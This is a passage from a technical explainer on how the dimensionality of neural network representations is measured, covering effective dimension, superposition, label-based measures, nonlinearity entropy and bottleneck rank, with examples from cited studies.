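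*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) reports a small effect of this kind. Its method compares two layers after keeping the directions that hold 99% of each layer's variance. Layers just before and after batch normalisation were nearly identical by this measure, and the small difference arose because normalisation changed which directions made up the 99%.

Weight decay gives a reason to prefer one scale over another. Let *a* be the length of a channel's vector of incoming weights and *b* the length of its vector of outgoing weights. The channel's influence on the next layer depends on the product *ab*, which rescaling leaves unchanged, but the penalty is proportional to *a*² + *b*². For a given product, the penalty is smallest when *a* = *b*. If both are 1, multiplying *a* by 10 and dividing *b* by 10 raises the sum from 2 to about 100.

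At this balance, *a*² equals *ab*, so if the channels' inputs are of similar size, each channel's variance is proportional to its influence on the next layer. The effective dimension would then count channels roughly according to how much the next layer uses them.

Real networks may be far from this balance. Training can stop before reaching it. Batch normalisation after the next layer also weakens the argument, because that layer can shrink all its weights together without changing the normalised output. The networks that memorised random labels were trained without weight decay, so no penalty pulled their channels towards this balance. Standardising the channels and measuring again would show how much a comparison depends on their scale.

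### More features than channels

A representation can have more features than channels, but its effective dimension cannot exceed the number of channels. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions in activation space and shows that small ReLU networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

A single channel has an effective dimension of 1 but can carry two features. For example, it can hold the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ of two features that are never negative and usually zero. A ReLU applied to the channel recovers *x*₁, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers *x*₂, except when both features are active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, then both are active on only 1% of the inputs where a given feature is active.

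The count depends on how the next layer reads the channel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show that when two features share one dimension, the ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while the best linear formula leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove error bounds that support some of the toy model's findings and are tight when features are very rare.

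In the same way, two channels can hold five features that point to the corners of a pentagon. If the features are independent and equally strong, the effective dimension is exactly 2. A formula can also assign each feature its share of a dimension:

share of feature *i* = |*w*ᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

Here *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a share of 1, and two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have a share of 0.5 each. Each feature in the pentagon has a share of 0.4, so the five shares add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The shares depend on the exponent in the numerator. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses |*w*ᵢ|² there and warns that this version can give a share of 1 to a feature about a millionth as strong as the others.

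These calculations require the feature directions, which are usually unknown in a trained network. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions. It has many more directions than the layer has channels, and a penalty during training keeps most of them inactive on any one input.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) applied the entropy formula to the output of such autoencoders. They replaced the variance ratios with each learned direction's share of the total activity over many inputs, so the result can exceed the number of channels.

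In 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 units, the entropy count had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value computed from the networks' weights. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 learned features were active on at least one input, and the paper reports an entropy count of 5,600 in its main text and about 10,000 in a figure. Both values are more than ten times the number of units, which the effective dimension can never exceed.

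This count does not use the labels either, and it has arbitrary settings of its own. When the penalty on activity was weak, the count kept growing with the size of the autoencoder, because the autoencoder split single features into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with identical settings. Shi and colleagues note that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests.

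Other studies use related formulas to compare the two quantities. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) computes a participation ratio from the lengths of the feature directions in a toy model. Superposition is present when the ratio exceeds the number of dimensions. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) divides the number of features by the entropy count of the axes they occupy, computed from singular values. For the pentagon, this gives 2.5 features per axis.

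This objection is limited because superposition does not occur in every network. Bereska and colleagues studied small networks that reverse or sort sequences, where most features are active on most inputs. They counted 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting. Performance collapsed when they compressed the networks into fewer dimensions than that, so these networks did not share dimensions between features.

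Even a final linear layer does not need one dimension per class. If a thousand classes are placed evenly around a circle, each gets the highest score in its own direction, but the scores of neighbouring classes differ by only about 0.00002. Noise would be larger than that difference, so practical networks need more than two dimensions.

### Copies and irrelevant variation

Copies of a feature add no new direction, but they change the effective dimension. Suppose a layer represents one feature in ten identical channels and an independent feature in one more, all with variance 1. The variances along the two active directions are 10 and 1, so the effective dimension is 1.36, compared with 2 without the copies. The formula correctly avoids counting eleven features, but it gives the copied feature more weight, as if it were more important.

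A network may need redundant copies of a feature for reliability. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced their feature count by up to half. They argue that each feature must then occupy several units to survive, which leaves room for fewer features.

Irrelevant variation, such as lighting and background in photographs, has the opposite effect. Some evidence suggests that training removes part of it. Shenk and colleagues trained a VGG13 network once on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and once on only the cats and dogs. In the two-class version, a smaller share of each layer's components was generally enough to reach 99% of the variance. This fits the idea that networks keep fewer directions when there is less to distinguish. But two classes of animal contain less variety than ten mixed classes, so the images could explain the difference.

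### Removing directions and measuring accuracy

A more direct test, like Yadav's, is to keep only a layer's strongest *k* principal components and see whether accuracy falls. The smallest *k* that preserves accuracy is an upper limit on the number of directions the network needs, because a better choice of directions might work with fewer.

In *Feature Space Saturation during Training* (2020), Richter, Shenk and colleagues did this in every hidden layer at once, without retraining the networks. They treated each image position as a separate sample, as Janik and Witaszczyk did. The table shows the average results for 26 VGG13 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

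| Variance kept in each layer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 99% | −1.78 |
| 99.4% | −0.37 |
| 99.6% | +0.05 (not significant) |
| 99.9% | +0.17 |

In VGG19, a deeper network, keeping 99.95% of the variance preserved accuracy and took 1,841 of the 5,860 dimensions across all layers. Across 20 network designs, the highest-variance components preserved accuracy much better than the same number of random directions. Variance is therefore a useful guide to which directions matter in these networks.

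The effective dimension is a poor guide to how many features separate the classes. Dropping the last 1% of the variance lowered accuracy by almost two points, so some very weak directions were useful, yet the effective dimension gives them little weight. Accuracy rose slightly when 99.9% of the variance was kept, which shows that the very weakest directions were harmful on balance. A single weighting by variance cannot distinguish these from the useful weak directions.

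Raghu and colleagues instead trained two copies of a convolutional network from different random weights and looked for directions along which the two copies' activations were strongly correlated. Features that both networks learn independently are more likely to be useful than features that only one learns. In a layer of 512 units, the best 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Even 100 units could not match the accuracy of the best 20 directions, which shows that the directions were spread over many units.

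In the network with an easy and a hard feature, Lampinen and colleagues kept only the strongest components. Keeping two preserved the easy answer perfectly, but the hard answer stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Removing the strongest components instead damaged the easy answer first.

Language models can depend much more on low-variance components. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, projected the activations between the layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, onto fewer dimensions and measured its perplexity. Before the projection, the perplexity was 47, meaning that the model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely ones. Keeping 8 of the 768 dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised the perplexity to 3,441. Keeping 256 preserved 99.9% of the variance, but the perplexity was still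 145.

Salfati also found that the output was about equally sensitive to a small disturbance in any direction. He defines importance as variance times sensitivity and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is uniform, importance is as concentrated as variance, so his conclusion doesn't fit his definition.

The first token of each text may explain part of the result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one direction in GPT-2 held 96.66% of the variance over all tokens, but 3.89% without the first position. The 95% of the variance that Salfati kept may therefore come mainly from the first token.

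The effective dimension cannot exceed 1.45 when one of 768 directions holds 96.66% of the variance, but it must be at least 25 when the largest share is 3.89%. Leaving out the first token doesn't always help. In the similar model Pythia-160M, the largest share fell only from 92% to 88%.

Directions with little variance can also be essential in smaller networks. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a recurrent network that tracks its location and learns where to stop for a reward. The sixth component accounted for 4.1% of the variance, but overriding its value cut performance on trials without a cue by 93%. The third component seemed to matter only when movement speeds differed from those in training. A projection test on ordinary data can therefore miss a feature that the network needs in unusual conditions.

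The strongest component can also control something superficial. In a case study of a few answers in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing this component at certain layers of a language model changed mainly the format of an answer, while removing the top three changed the reasoning as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that principal components did worse than most other methods in recent benchmarks for detecting concepts in language models and steering their output.

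### Networks with known features

In some networks, the features can be derived exactly from mathematics. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, trained networks to add two numbers modulo a prime *p*. A known solution places each number *n* on several circles, at the angle 2π*kn*/*p* on the circle with frequency *k*, so that adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles.

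Each circle needs two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. Over all *p* numbers, these coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the effective dimension is exactly twice the number of frequencies. For *p* = 47, using all 23 frequencies gives an effective dimension of 46. A researcher who knows that each feature takes two dimensions can halve this to get the correct number of features.

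TwoNN, the nearest-neighbour method for intrinsic dimension, fails on the same points. The two nearest neighbours of every number are equally far away, so the ratio of their distances is always 1 and the method has no slope to estimate. On a trained network's slightly irregular points, it estimated 68 dimensions in a 64-dimensional space.

The next layer supports the formula less well. Kam and colleagues used units that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. If a unit receives one cosine wave for the first number *a* and another for the second number *b*, both with frequency *k*, its square contains four waves, which depend on *a* + *b*, *a* − *b*, 2*a* and 2*b*. The output layer needs only the *a* + *b* wave, and the others cancel when it combines many units with different phases.

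If the phases are random, the four waves account for 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the layer's variance. Each wave takes up two directions, so the effective dimension is 6.6 for each frequency. Only two of these eight directions contribute to the answer. The other six are by-products of the squaring, and the formula does not distinguish them from the useful ones, even in a network that solves its task perfectly.

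Kam and colleagues also counted the frequencies directly, using a participation ratio of their strengths in the first layer's weights. For *p* = 47, this count explained 90% of the variation in performance between networks. Across clock sizes, it explained only 59%, while the number of units explained 92%. Networks that used about 20 frequencies differed in loss by a factor of 2,500.

Four frequencies are enough to solve the task exactly, so a network with 20 has many more than it needs. A model with no adjustable parameters, which assigns each unit to a frequency at random, explained 91% of the variation in the number of frequencies. That number therefore depended mostly on how many units the network had, so even a correct count of the features a network uses can be a poor measure of how many the task requires.

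Bereska and colleagues trained a network to do addition on a 53-hour clock. It memorised the training examples before it found the general rule. Their feature count dropped sharply when the network found the rule, around epoch 60. Like the random-label networks of Janik and Witaszczyk, this network represented more features while it was memorising.

### Counts that use the labels

Other measures include the labels in the calculation. Three of them differ in how they do so.

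| Measure | What it takes in | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant dimension | A layer's activations, a similarity function and the labels | How many leading components are needed to predict the labels |
| Manifold capacity | A layer's activations, grouped by class | How many classes per channel a flat cut can divide into two arbitrary groups |
| Nearest-neighbour error | A layer's activations and the labels | The share of images whose nearest neighbour has a different label |

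Braun, Buhmann and Müller introduced the relevant dimension in 2008. A function called a kernel measures the similarity of every pair of samples, and a version of principal component analysis finds the main patterns in the resulting table. These patterns can describe curved structure that ordinary principal components miss. The labels are then written as a combination of the patterns. If the kernel suits the task, the leading patterns contain nearly all the information about the labels, and the rest contain noise.

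Montavon, Braun and Müller applied this approach to deep networks in 2011, and Richter and colleagues name their work as an inspiration. For each layer, they predicted the labels from a growing number of leading patterns. In trained networks, deeper layers generally needed fewer patterns to reach a given accuracy. Shuffling the labels would change the number of patterns needed but not the effective dimension.

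The relevant dimension still orders the patterns by strength. If the classes depend only on the third strongest pattern, the count is 3, because it includes the two stronger but irrelevant patterns. In the network with an easy and a hard feature, the hard answer would therefore have a higher count than the easy one, even though each depends on a single direction.

Manifold capacity treats all the activations for one class as a single shape, called a class manifold. Cohen and colleagues applied it to deep networks in 2020. Suppose a layer has *N* channels, and *P* classes are split at random into two groups. The capacity is the largest ratio *P*/*N* at which a hyperplane can usually separate the groups.

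If each class is a single point, the limit is 2, so 512 channels can handle about 1,024 classes. Now suppose each class also extends without limit in *D* directions of its own. The cut has to run parallel to all of these, which uses up *PD* of the *N* dimensions. The *P* classes behave like points in the remaining space, so *P* = 2(*N* − *PD*), and

capacity = *P*/*N* = 2/(2*D* + 1)

With *D* = 10, the 512 channels can handle only about 48 classes. Real classes have limited extent, so the capacity lies between these extremes and depends on both the size and the dimension of the shapes.

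This calculation separates two kinds of dimension that the effective dimension combines. Classes are easier to separate when their centres spread over more directions, but harder to separate when the images within each class do. Either kind of spread can raise the effective dimension. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* cites work by Cohen and colleagues, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) and Chou and colleagues (2025), which found that dimension tends to fall through the successive stages of both convolutional networks and the visual cortex, making the classes easier to separate. Capacity uses the class of each image but averages over random splits, so it does not describe any single task.

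The nearest-neighbour error needs no assumptions about the shape of the classes. Ho (2022), in *Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning*, took each image in turn, found the nearest other image in a layer's activations and checked whether the two had the same label. An earlier comparison of 22 measures had found that this error best predicted how well a classifier would perform.

In a small network trained on MNIST, the error generally fell from layer to layer, and early training reduced it most in the last layers. After the first few epochs, the error kept falling on the training images but hardly changed on the test images, which indicates overfitting.

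Ho then measured pretrained ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-100. The error fell across many layers, but mostly in the last ones. Janik and Witaszczyk had found that, on the same dataset, the effective dimension of ResNet-56 rises through most of the network. The two studies used separately trained networks and different rows, but their results suggest that a layer can gain many directions without bringing images of the same class much closer together.

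Even a measure that uses the labels can depend on the scale of the channels. Multiplying one irrelevant channel by 10 makes it dominate the distances between images, so an image's nearest neighbour may come from another class. Many of the batch normalisation layers in Ho's networks raised the error, possibly because they rescale channels.

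## Whether dimension measures how hard a computation is

Janik and Witaszczyk presented the effective dimension as a partial measure of complexity. It depends only on the covariances between a layer's output channels, so it does not reflect how nonlinear the computation was. They paired it with the nonlinearity entropy to account for this.

### The entropy of switching

As explained earlier, a ReLU unit adds nonlinearity only by switching on and off. Janik and Witaszczyk define a variable *z* for each unit, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the unit is on for a share *p* of the samples, the entropy of *z* in bits is

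*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy of a unit's on/off state is 1 bit if the unit is on half the time, 0.47 bits if it is on 90% of the time, and zero if it never switches.

The nonlinearity entropy of a layer is the entropy of the whole pattern of ones and zeros across its units. Two units that are each on half the time give 2 bits if they switch independently and 1 bit if they always switch together. In a convolutional layer, each image position is one sample and each channel is one unit, as in the calculation of effective dimension.

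Counting how often each pattern occurs does not work for large layers. With 64 channels there are about 18 quintillion possible patterns, and 10,000 test images give only 640,000 rows in the last stage of ResNet-56. Even if every row had a different pattern, counting would give an entropy estimate of log₂ 640,000, or 19.3 bits, although the true entropy could be as high as 64 bits.

Janik and Witaszczyk instead estimated the entropy one unit at a time. The probability of a pattern is the probability of the first unit's state, times the probability of the second unit's state given the first, and so on. The entropy is therefore the sum of the average losses of an ideal predictor that predicts each unit from the ones before it. For each unit, they trained a classifier made of 100 small decision trees and measured its loss on rows held out from training. A real classifier can't have a lower average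 loss than the ideal predictor, so with unlimited data the result is an upper bound. Each tree had at most three levels, so the method could miss a dependence that involves many units at once, and the units would then seem to switch more independently than they do.

### What the entropy adds

Janik and Witaszczyk plotted nonlinearity entropy against effective dimension for the last stage of ResNet-56. The image datasets lay along a roughly straight band, with harder datasets higher on both measures, so the two rank these tasks similarly. But they differed in networks that memorised random labels, where nonlinearity entropy was fairly high in every stage and effective dimension was low until the last one.

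A layer's entropy can rise because each unit is on closer to half the time, or because the units switch more independently of each other. Janik and Witaszczyk ruled out the first explanation because, on average, units in the last stage were on for close to half of the samples in every dataset. This is weak evidence, because the average would also be 0.5 if half the units were on 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, yet each unit would have only 0.47 bits of entropy. The average entropy of the individual units would have been a better check.

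Their evidence for independence is more direct. The normalised total correlation is

(sum of the single-unit entropies − joint entropy) / sum of the single-unit entropies

The measure is zero when all units switch independently and 63/64 when 64 units always switch together. In the last stage it was lower for harder datasets, so the units there switched more independently.

The power-law decline during training, described earlier for CIFAR-10, also appeared on other datasets, with different exponents −*α*:

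| Dataset | Exponent *α* | Fall for each doubling of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| KMNIST | 0.07 | 5% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.22 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.24 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 1.52 | 65% |

The exponent rises with difficulty, but it also depends on the learning rate. Halving the learning rate on CIFAR-10 changed the exponent by 0.08, four times the difference between the exponents for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. The exponent for random labels comes only from epochs 40 to 80, a single doubling, which is too short a range to show that the decline follows a power law.

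Entropy can be low even when units switch independently. In the mouse visual cortex recordings, the normalised total correlation in the primary area was only about 0.02, but the neurons there were active in less than 1% of time intervals on average, which limits them to about 0.07 bits each.

### Linear regions

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region, the pattern of on and off units across the network stays the same, so the network is linear there. Crossing into a neighbouring region switches a unit on or off. Earlier researchers had measured a network's flexibility by counting these regions, whose number can grow exponentially with depth.

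Unlike a count of regions, the entropy weights each region by its share of the data. A single unit always divides the input space into two regions. If half the data lie in each, the entropy is 1 bit, but if only one input in a thousand falls in one of them, the entropy is about 0.01 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of regions, just as the exponential of *S* gives an effective number of directions.

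Hanin and Rolnick found in 2019 that the number of regions levels off during training, at a value that depends little on width after adjusting for network size. Janik and Witaszczyk repeated their setup with small fully connected networks on MNIST. The entropy, normalised for network size, settled around 0.37 whether the layers had 20 or 40 units, so the total entropy must roughly double when the width doubles, even though the task is the same. Like the effective dimension, the nonlinearity entropy depends on both the task and the network.

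### Small cases where dimension and difficulty part

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No straight line separates the inputs 01 and 10 from 00 and 11, so a network needs a nonlinear layer to compute XOR. The table compares a layer that just copies the bits with two hidden layers that solve the problem, when all four inputs are equally common.

| Hidden layer | Effective dimension | Nonlinearity entropy |
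|---|---|---|
| Copies of the two bits | 2 | 0 bits |
| OR and AND | 1.89 | 1.5 bits |
| Sum and AND | 1.29 | 0.81 bits |

In the second row, one unit computes AND and the other computes the negation of OR. Each has a variance of 3/16, and their covariance has magnitude 1/16. The eigenvalues are 1/4 and 1/8, so the variance ratios are 2/3 and 1/3 and the effective dimension is 1.89. XOR equals OR minus AND, and it varies only along the direction with the smaller eigenvalue. In the third row, one unit adds the bits and never switches off, and XOR is the sum minus twice the AND.

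Copying the bits does not solve the task, yet it has the highest dimension of the three. Two correct solutions to the same task have quite different dimensions, so dimension cannot depend on the task alone.

The entropy ranks the copying layer correctly here, but it can overstate how much other layers compute. For a number *x* that is positive half the time, one unit can output ReLU(*x*) and another ReLU(−*x*). Their difference is *x*, so the layer has computed nothing, yet its entropy is 1 bit. A wide layer of random ReLU units could have a high entropy for the same reason.

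The gap between effective dimension and the difficulty of the computation grows with the number of classes. Suppose the input is a list of 100 numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0, and the position of the 1 is the class. In a layer that copies this list, a hyperplane already separates each class from the others, and no unit needs to switch on or off. If the classes are equally common, the layer's effective dimension is 99, the same as after full neural collapse on 100 classes. Adding up the dimensions of successive layers does not fix the problem, since ten layers that only copy the input would total 990.

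Suppose the input is 100 random bits and the task is to decide whether the number of ones is odd. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so the network has to use all the bits and their interactions. But there are only two classes, so after full collapse the last hidden layer has an effective dimension of 1.

Recurrent networks are a less artificial case. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) builds networks for four tasks, from a simple binary choice to weighing evidence according to context. Rank-two connections were enough for the context-dependent tasks. The paper also notes that activity in such networks has a low dimension that grows with task complexity, so dimension can still rank tasks by complexity even when it is low.

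These examples are consistent with the ordering of image datasets that Janik and Witaszczyk found, because their networks had the same architecture and the main datasets had ten classes each. But the examples show that the ordering is an empirical regularity of networks trained in a certain way and does not follow from the formula.

### Computing on encrypted data

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it cannot read. Each step takes encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted result that only someone with the key can decrypt. Such schemes can carry out any algebraic circuit.

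Encrypted data are meant to be indistinguishable from random numbers. The effective dimension is quick to compute, so if it reliably differed between the encrypted steps of an easy calculation and those of a hard one, an attacker could use it to learn something about the hidden data. In a secure scheme, encrypted numbers of the same format must therefore have almost the same effective dimension whatever they represent.

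There is no reason to expect trained networks to hide their features in this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar practical limits push brains and networks towards simpler formats. If they are right, any connection between dimension and difficulty comes from pressures such as limited resources and training, which is where theorists have looked for it.

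### A limit set by the task's size

Neuroscientists often find that the activity of a hundred neurons occupies fewer than ten dimensions. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, attribute this to the simplicity of the tasks animals perform in experiments. They define a quantity called neural task complexity and prove that it limits the dimension of the activity.

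Suppose a monkey reaches for a target, and the movement takes a time *T*. The average activity traces a path through a space with one axis per neuron. Neurons do not change instantly, so the pattern looks much the same until a certain time *τ*, the correlation time, has passed. The path can then turn into a new direction only about *T*/*τ* times. Gao and colleagues calculate the constant as √(2/π), or about 0.8. If the monkey reaches in all directions, the same argument applies to the angle, which covers 2π radians and has a correlation width Δ. Multiplying the two limits gives

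neural task complexity = √(2/π) · *T*/*τ* × √(2/π) · 2π/Δ = 4*T*/(*τ*Δ)

With more task variables, each contributes a factor equal to its range divided by its correlation length. The theorem is that the participation ratio cannot exceed either the product of these factors or the number of recorded neurons.

Gao and colleagues tested it on recordings from the motor areas of two monkeys that reached in eight directions:

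| | Neurons recorded | Neural task complexity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey H | 109 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Monkey G | 42 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

The dimension was much closer to the limit set by the task than to the number of neurons. Discarding a third or two thirds of the neurons for monkey H hardly changed the dimension, while analysing shorter stretches of the movement reduced it in proportion to *T*/*τ*. They conclude that recording more neurons during the same task would not reveal more dimensions, a prediction already made in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015).

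This theorem connects dimension to a task, but it concerns something narrower than difficulty. The range of the task variables comes from the experiment, while the correlation lengths come from the recorded activity. Under the theorem, two tasks with the same range, such as reaching accurately and reaching roughly, differ only if the neurons respond more sharply in one of them. Ganguli, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, attributing the dimension partly to the task's complexity and partly to how the brain represents the task.

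The theorem also gives only an upper limit on dimension. A random smooth surface reaches that limit, but Gao and colleagues construct a fast circuit whose activity has a far lower dimension because its connections amplify only a few directions.

The theorem also does not cover the entropy formula, which never gives a smaller count than the participation ratio. If a random surface reaches the limit and its variances fall off along a bell curve, the entropy count is about 17% above the limit. The entropy count does stay within a simpler limit for a finite set of *P* stimuli. Neural task complexity is then *P*, and no formula can count more than *P* directions in the averaged responses to *P* stimuli.

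### Bottleneck rank

Another theory starts from the size of the network's weights. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, defines the bottleneck rank of a function as the smallest *k* for which the function splits into two steps, where the first maps the input to *k* numbers and the second maps those numbers to the output. Both steps must be continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, the kind ReLU networks compute.

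Weight decay favours functions that a network can represent with small weights. Suppose a deep network reduces its input to *k* numbers in the first few layers and builds the output from them in the last few. Each layer in between only has to pass the *k* numbers along, which takes *k* weights of 1 and so adds *k* to the sum of squared weights. In a very deep network these middle layers contribute most of this sum, so the solution with the smallest *k* has the smallest weight penalty.

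Jacot studied the smallest sum of squared weights that a fully connected network needs to represent a given function, divided by the number of layers. He proved that, for wide enough networks with ReLUs or similar units, the limit of this quantity as the number of layers grows is at least the Jacobian rank and at most the bottleneck rank. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which small changes to an input can move the output. For some functions the two ranks are equal, so the limit is known exactly. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

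One experiment used a 13-layer network trained on 500 examples of a function with 50 inputs, 50 outputs and a rank of 4. The network's middle layers had about four significant directions, and their ReLUs had almost no effect. Such layers would have a low nonlinearity entropy, and their effective dimension would count the same few features again at each layer.

### What a low rank means

The bottleneck rank cannot exceed the number of outputs, so any function with a single output has a rank of at most 1, however hard it is to compute. XOR has rank 1 because the sum of the two bits determines it. Deciding whether 100 bits contain an odd number of ones also has rank 1, while copying two independent numbers has rank 2. The rank measures how many numbers have to pass through the narrowest point, not how much work is done on either side of it.

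Another problem is that a function of rank 1 can fit any finite training set. The network can map every input to its own point on a line, then bend the line so that it passes through all the outputs. In an extremely deep network, this solution has the smallest parameter norm, even if the true function has a higher rank. With more data it needs a larger norm, because a line through *N* points scattered over *k* dimensions has a length that grows as *N*^(1−1/*k*), and a function that follows such a line has to be very steep. For 10,000 points on a square, the length is proportional to 100. Jacot argues that the network recovers the true rank at intermediate depths, over a range that widens as the dataset grows. He never saw training settle on a rank below the true one.

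Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, calculated the next term for networks of finite depth. The cost of a function is approximately

number of layers × rank + irregularity

where the irregularity is larger for steeper functions. For example, suppose a function of rank 5 has an irregularity of 20 and another that fits the data equally well has a rank of 2 and an irregularity of 60. The costs at 10 layers are 70 and 80, and at 20 layers they are 120 and 100, so the deeper network prefers the lower rank.

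Trained networks showed the same dependence on depth. On artificial data with a true rank of 2, Jacot found that the rank the networks settled on fell in steps as depth increased, though it often stayed above the true rank. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and all the weights shrank to zero. A layer's dimension can thus depend on how many other layers the network has, even when the task and data stay the same.

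The 2023 paper also proves that in very deep networks almost every layer has approximately the same number of significant directions if the learning rate is large enough. This result is again about rank, not the entropy formula. The rank is an upper bound on the effective dimension if the remaining variance is negligible, but the effective dimension can be much lower. For example, three directions with variances of 100, 10 and 1 have a rank of 3 and an effective dimension of 1.4.

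### Residual networks and training

ResNet-56, the network Janik and Witaszczyk studied, has skip connections, which pass numbers along without any weights, so the argument about the weights needed in the middle layers seems to fail. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) studies an intermediate design in which the skip connections leak, so passing numbers along still requires some weights.

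*On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) shows that ordinary skip connections can also favour low rank, because the layers that bring the input in and take the output out still have weights. For a very deep network without ReLUs and with two weight matrices in each cell, the penalty on each singular value *σ* of the function is *σ* up to a threshold *λ*, and *λ*(1 + log(*σ*/*λ*)) above it. The threshold reflects how heavily training penalises the weights inside the cells compared with those at the two ends. If *λ* is 0.01, the penalty on a direction with a singular value of 100 is only 1.8 times the penalty on one with a singular value of 1, so the total penalty comes close to counting directions. If *λ* is above 100, the penalty is 100 times as large. The paper extends the preference for low bottleneck rank to networks with ReLUs when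 *λ* is very small.

It is unclear whether real ResNets are in that range. The theory for fully connected networks predicts that dimension stays low and roughly constant through the middle layers, but Janik and Witaszczyk found that it rose through most of ResNet-56. Their result is not a fair test of the theory, because they measured single image positions in a convolutional network of moderate depth.

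Theory also suggests how training could match the dimension to the task. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied fully connected networks with very small initial weights. The weights barely change at first, then escape from near zero along some direction in weight space. The authors proved that in the direction of fastest escape, the activations of the deeper layers are close to rank 1 and the ReLUs have little effect. They conjecture that training then goes through a series of plateaus, raising the bottleneck rank only when the current one cannot fit the data. If so, training would tend to stop near the lowest rank that fits the data.

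An early phase dominated by one direction would fit the explanation suggested above for the dip in highway networks, though the theory does not cover that architecture.

Other results weaken the idea that a low rank indicates an easy task. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) shows that weight decay makes weight matrices low-rank on average regardless of how well the network performs. In its experiments, stronger decay lowered the rank further, even in networks that made many mistakes. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found that models trained with very high weight decay had a much lower rank than others and still worked on new data, so the others used more directions than the task required.

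### Degrees of freedom and circuit size

Statisticians measure the complexity of a fitted model by how closely its predictions follow the data. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Zhou and Landsittel, 2026) applies this idea to networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no labels. The method flips a few labels at a time, retrains the network and records how far the predictions for those examples move. It repeats this until every label has been flipped once, then adds up the changes. A model that always predicts the average label has 1 degree of freedom, and a network that memorises 200 labels has 200.

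This measure uses the labels, unlike the effective dimension, but it needs many rounds of training. Flipping the labels of 200 examples, 20 at a time, takes ten rounds for one pass, and Zhou and Landsittel repeated each simulation 100 times. They found the measure more stable than a cross-validation estimate, and the two agreed only when the model described the data well.

Degrees of freedom do not measure how hard the rule is either. Suppose a flexible network learns from 10,000 noisy examples spread evenly over the four possible inputs of two bits, and predicts the average label for each input. Changing one label moves the prediction for that input by 1/2,500 of the change. Summed over all 10,000 examples, this gives 4 degrees of freedom, whether the labels follow XOR or just repeat the first bit.

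Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, returns to circuit size, the idea that first motivated Janik and Witaszczyk. He considers functions for which halving the allowed error more than quadruples the number of gates in the smallest circuit. For ResNets, he defines a weighted sum of the absolute values of the parameters, in which a connection counts for more if it has more influence on the output. For these functions, finding the ResNet with the smallest sum is almost equivalent to finding a small circuit.

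The equivalence is loose because the resulting circuit may have as many gates as the square of the smallest possible number, up to constants. If 1,000 gates are enough, the resulting circuit may have about a million. Jacot has not proved that ordinary training finds the network with the smallest sum. The quantity concerns the number of operations a computation needs and does not use the dimension of any layer.
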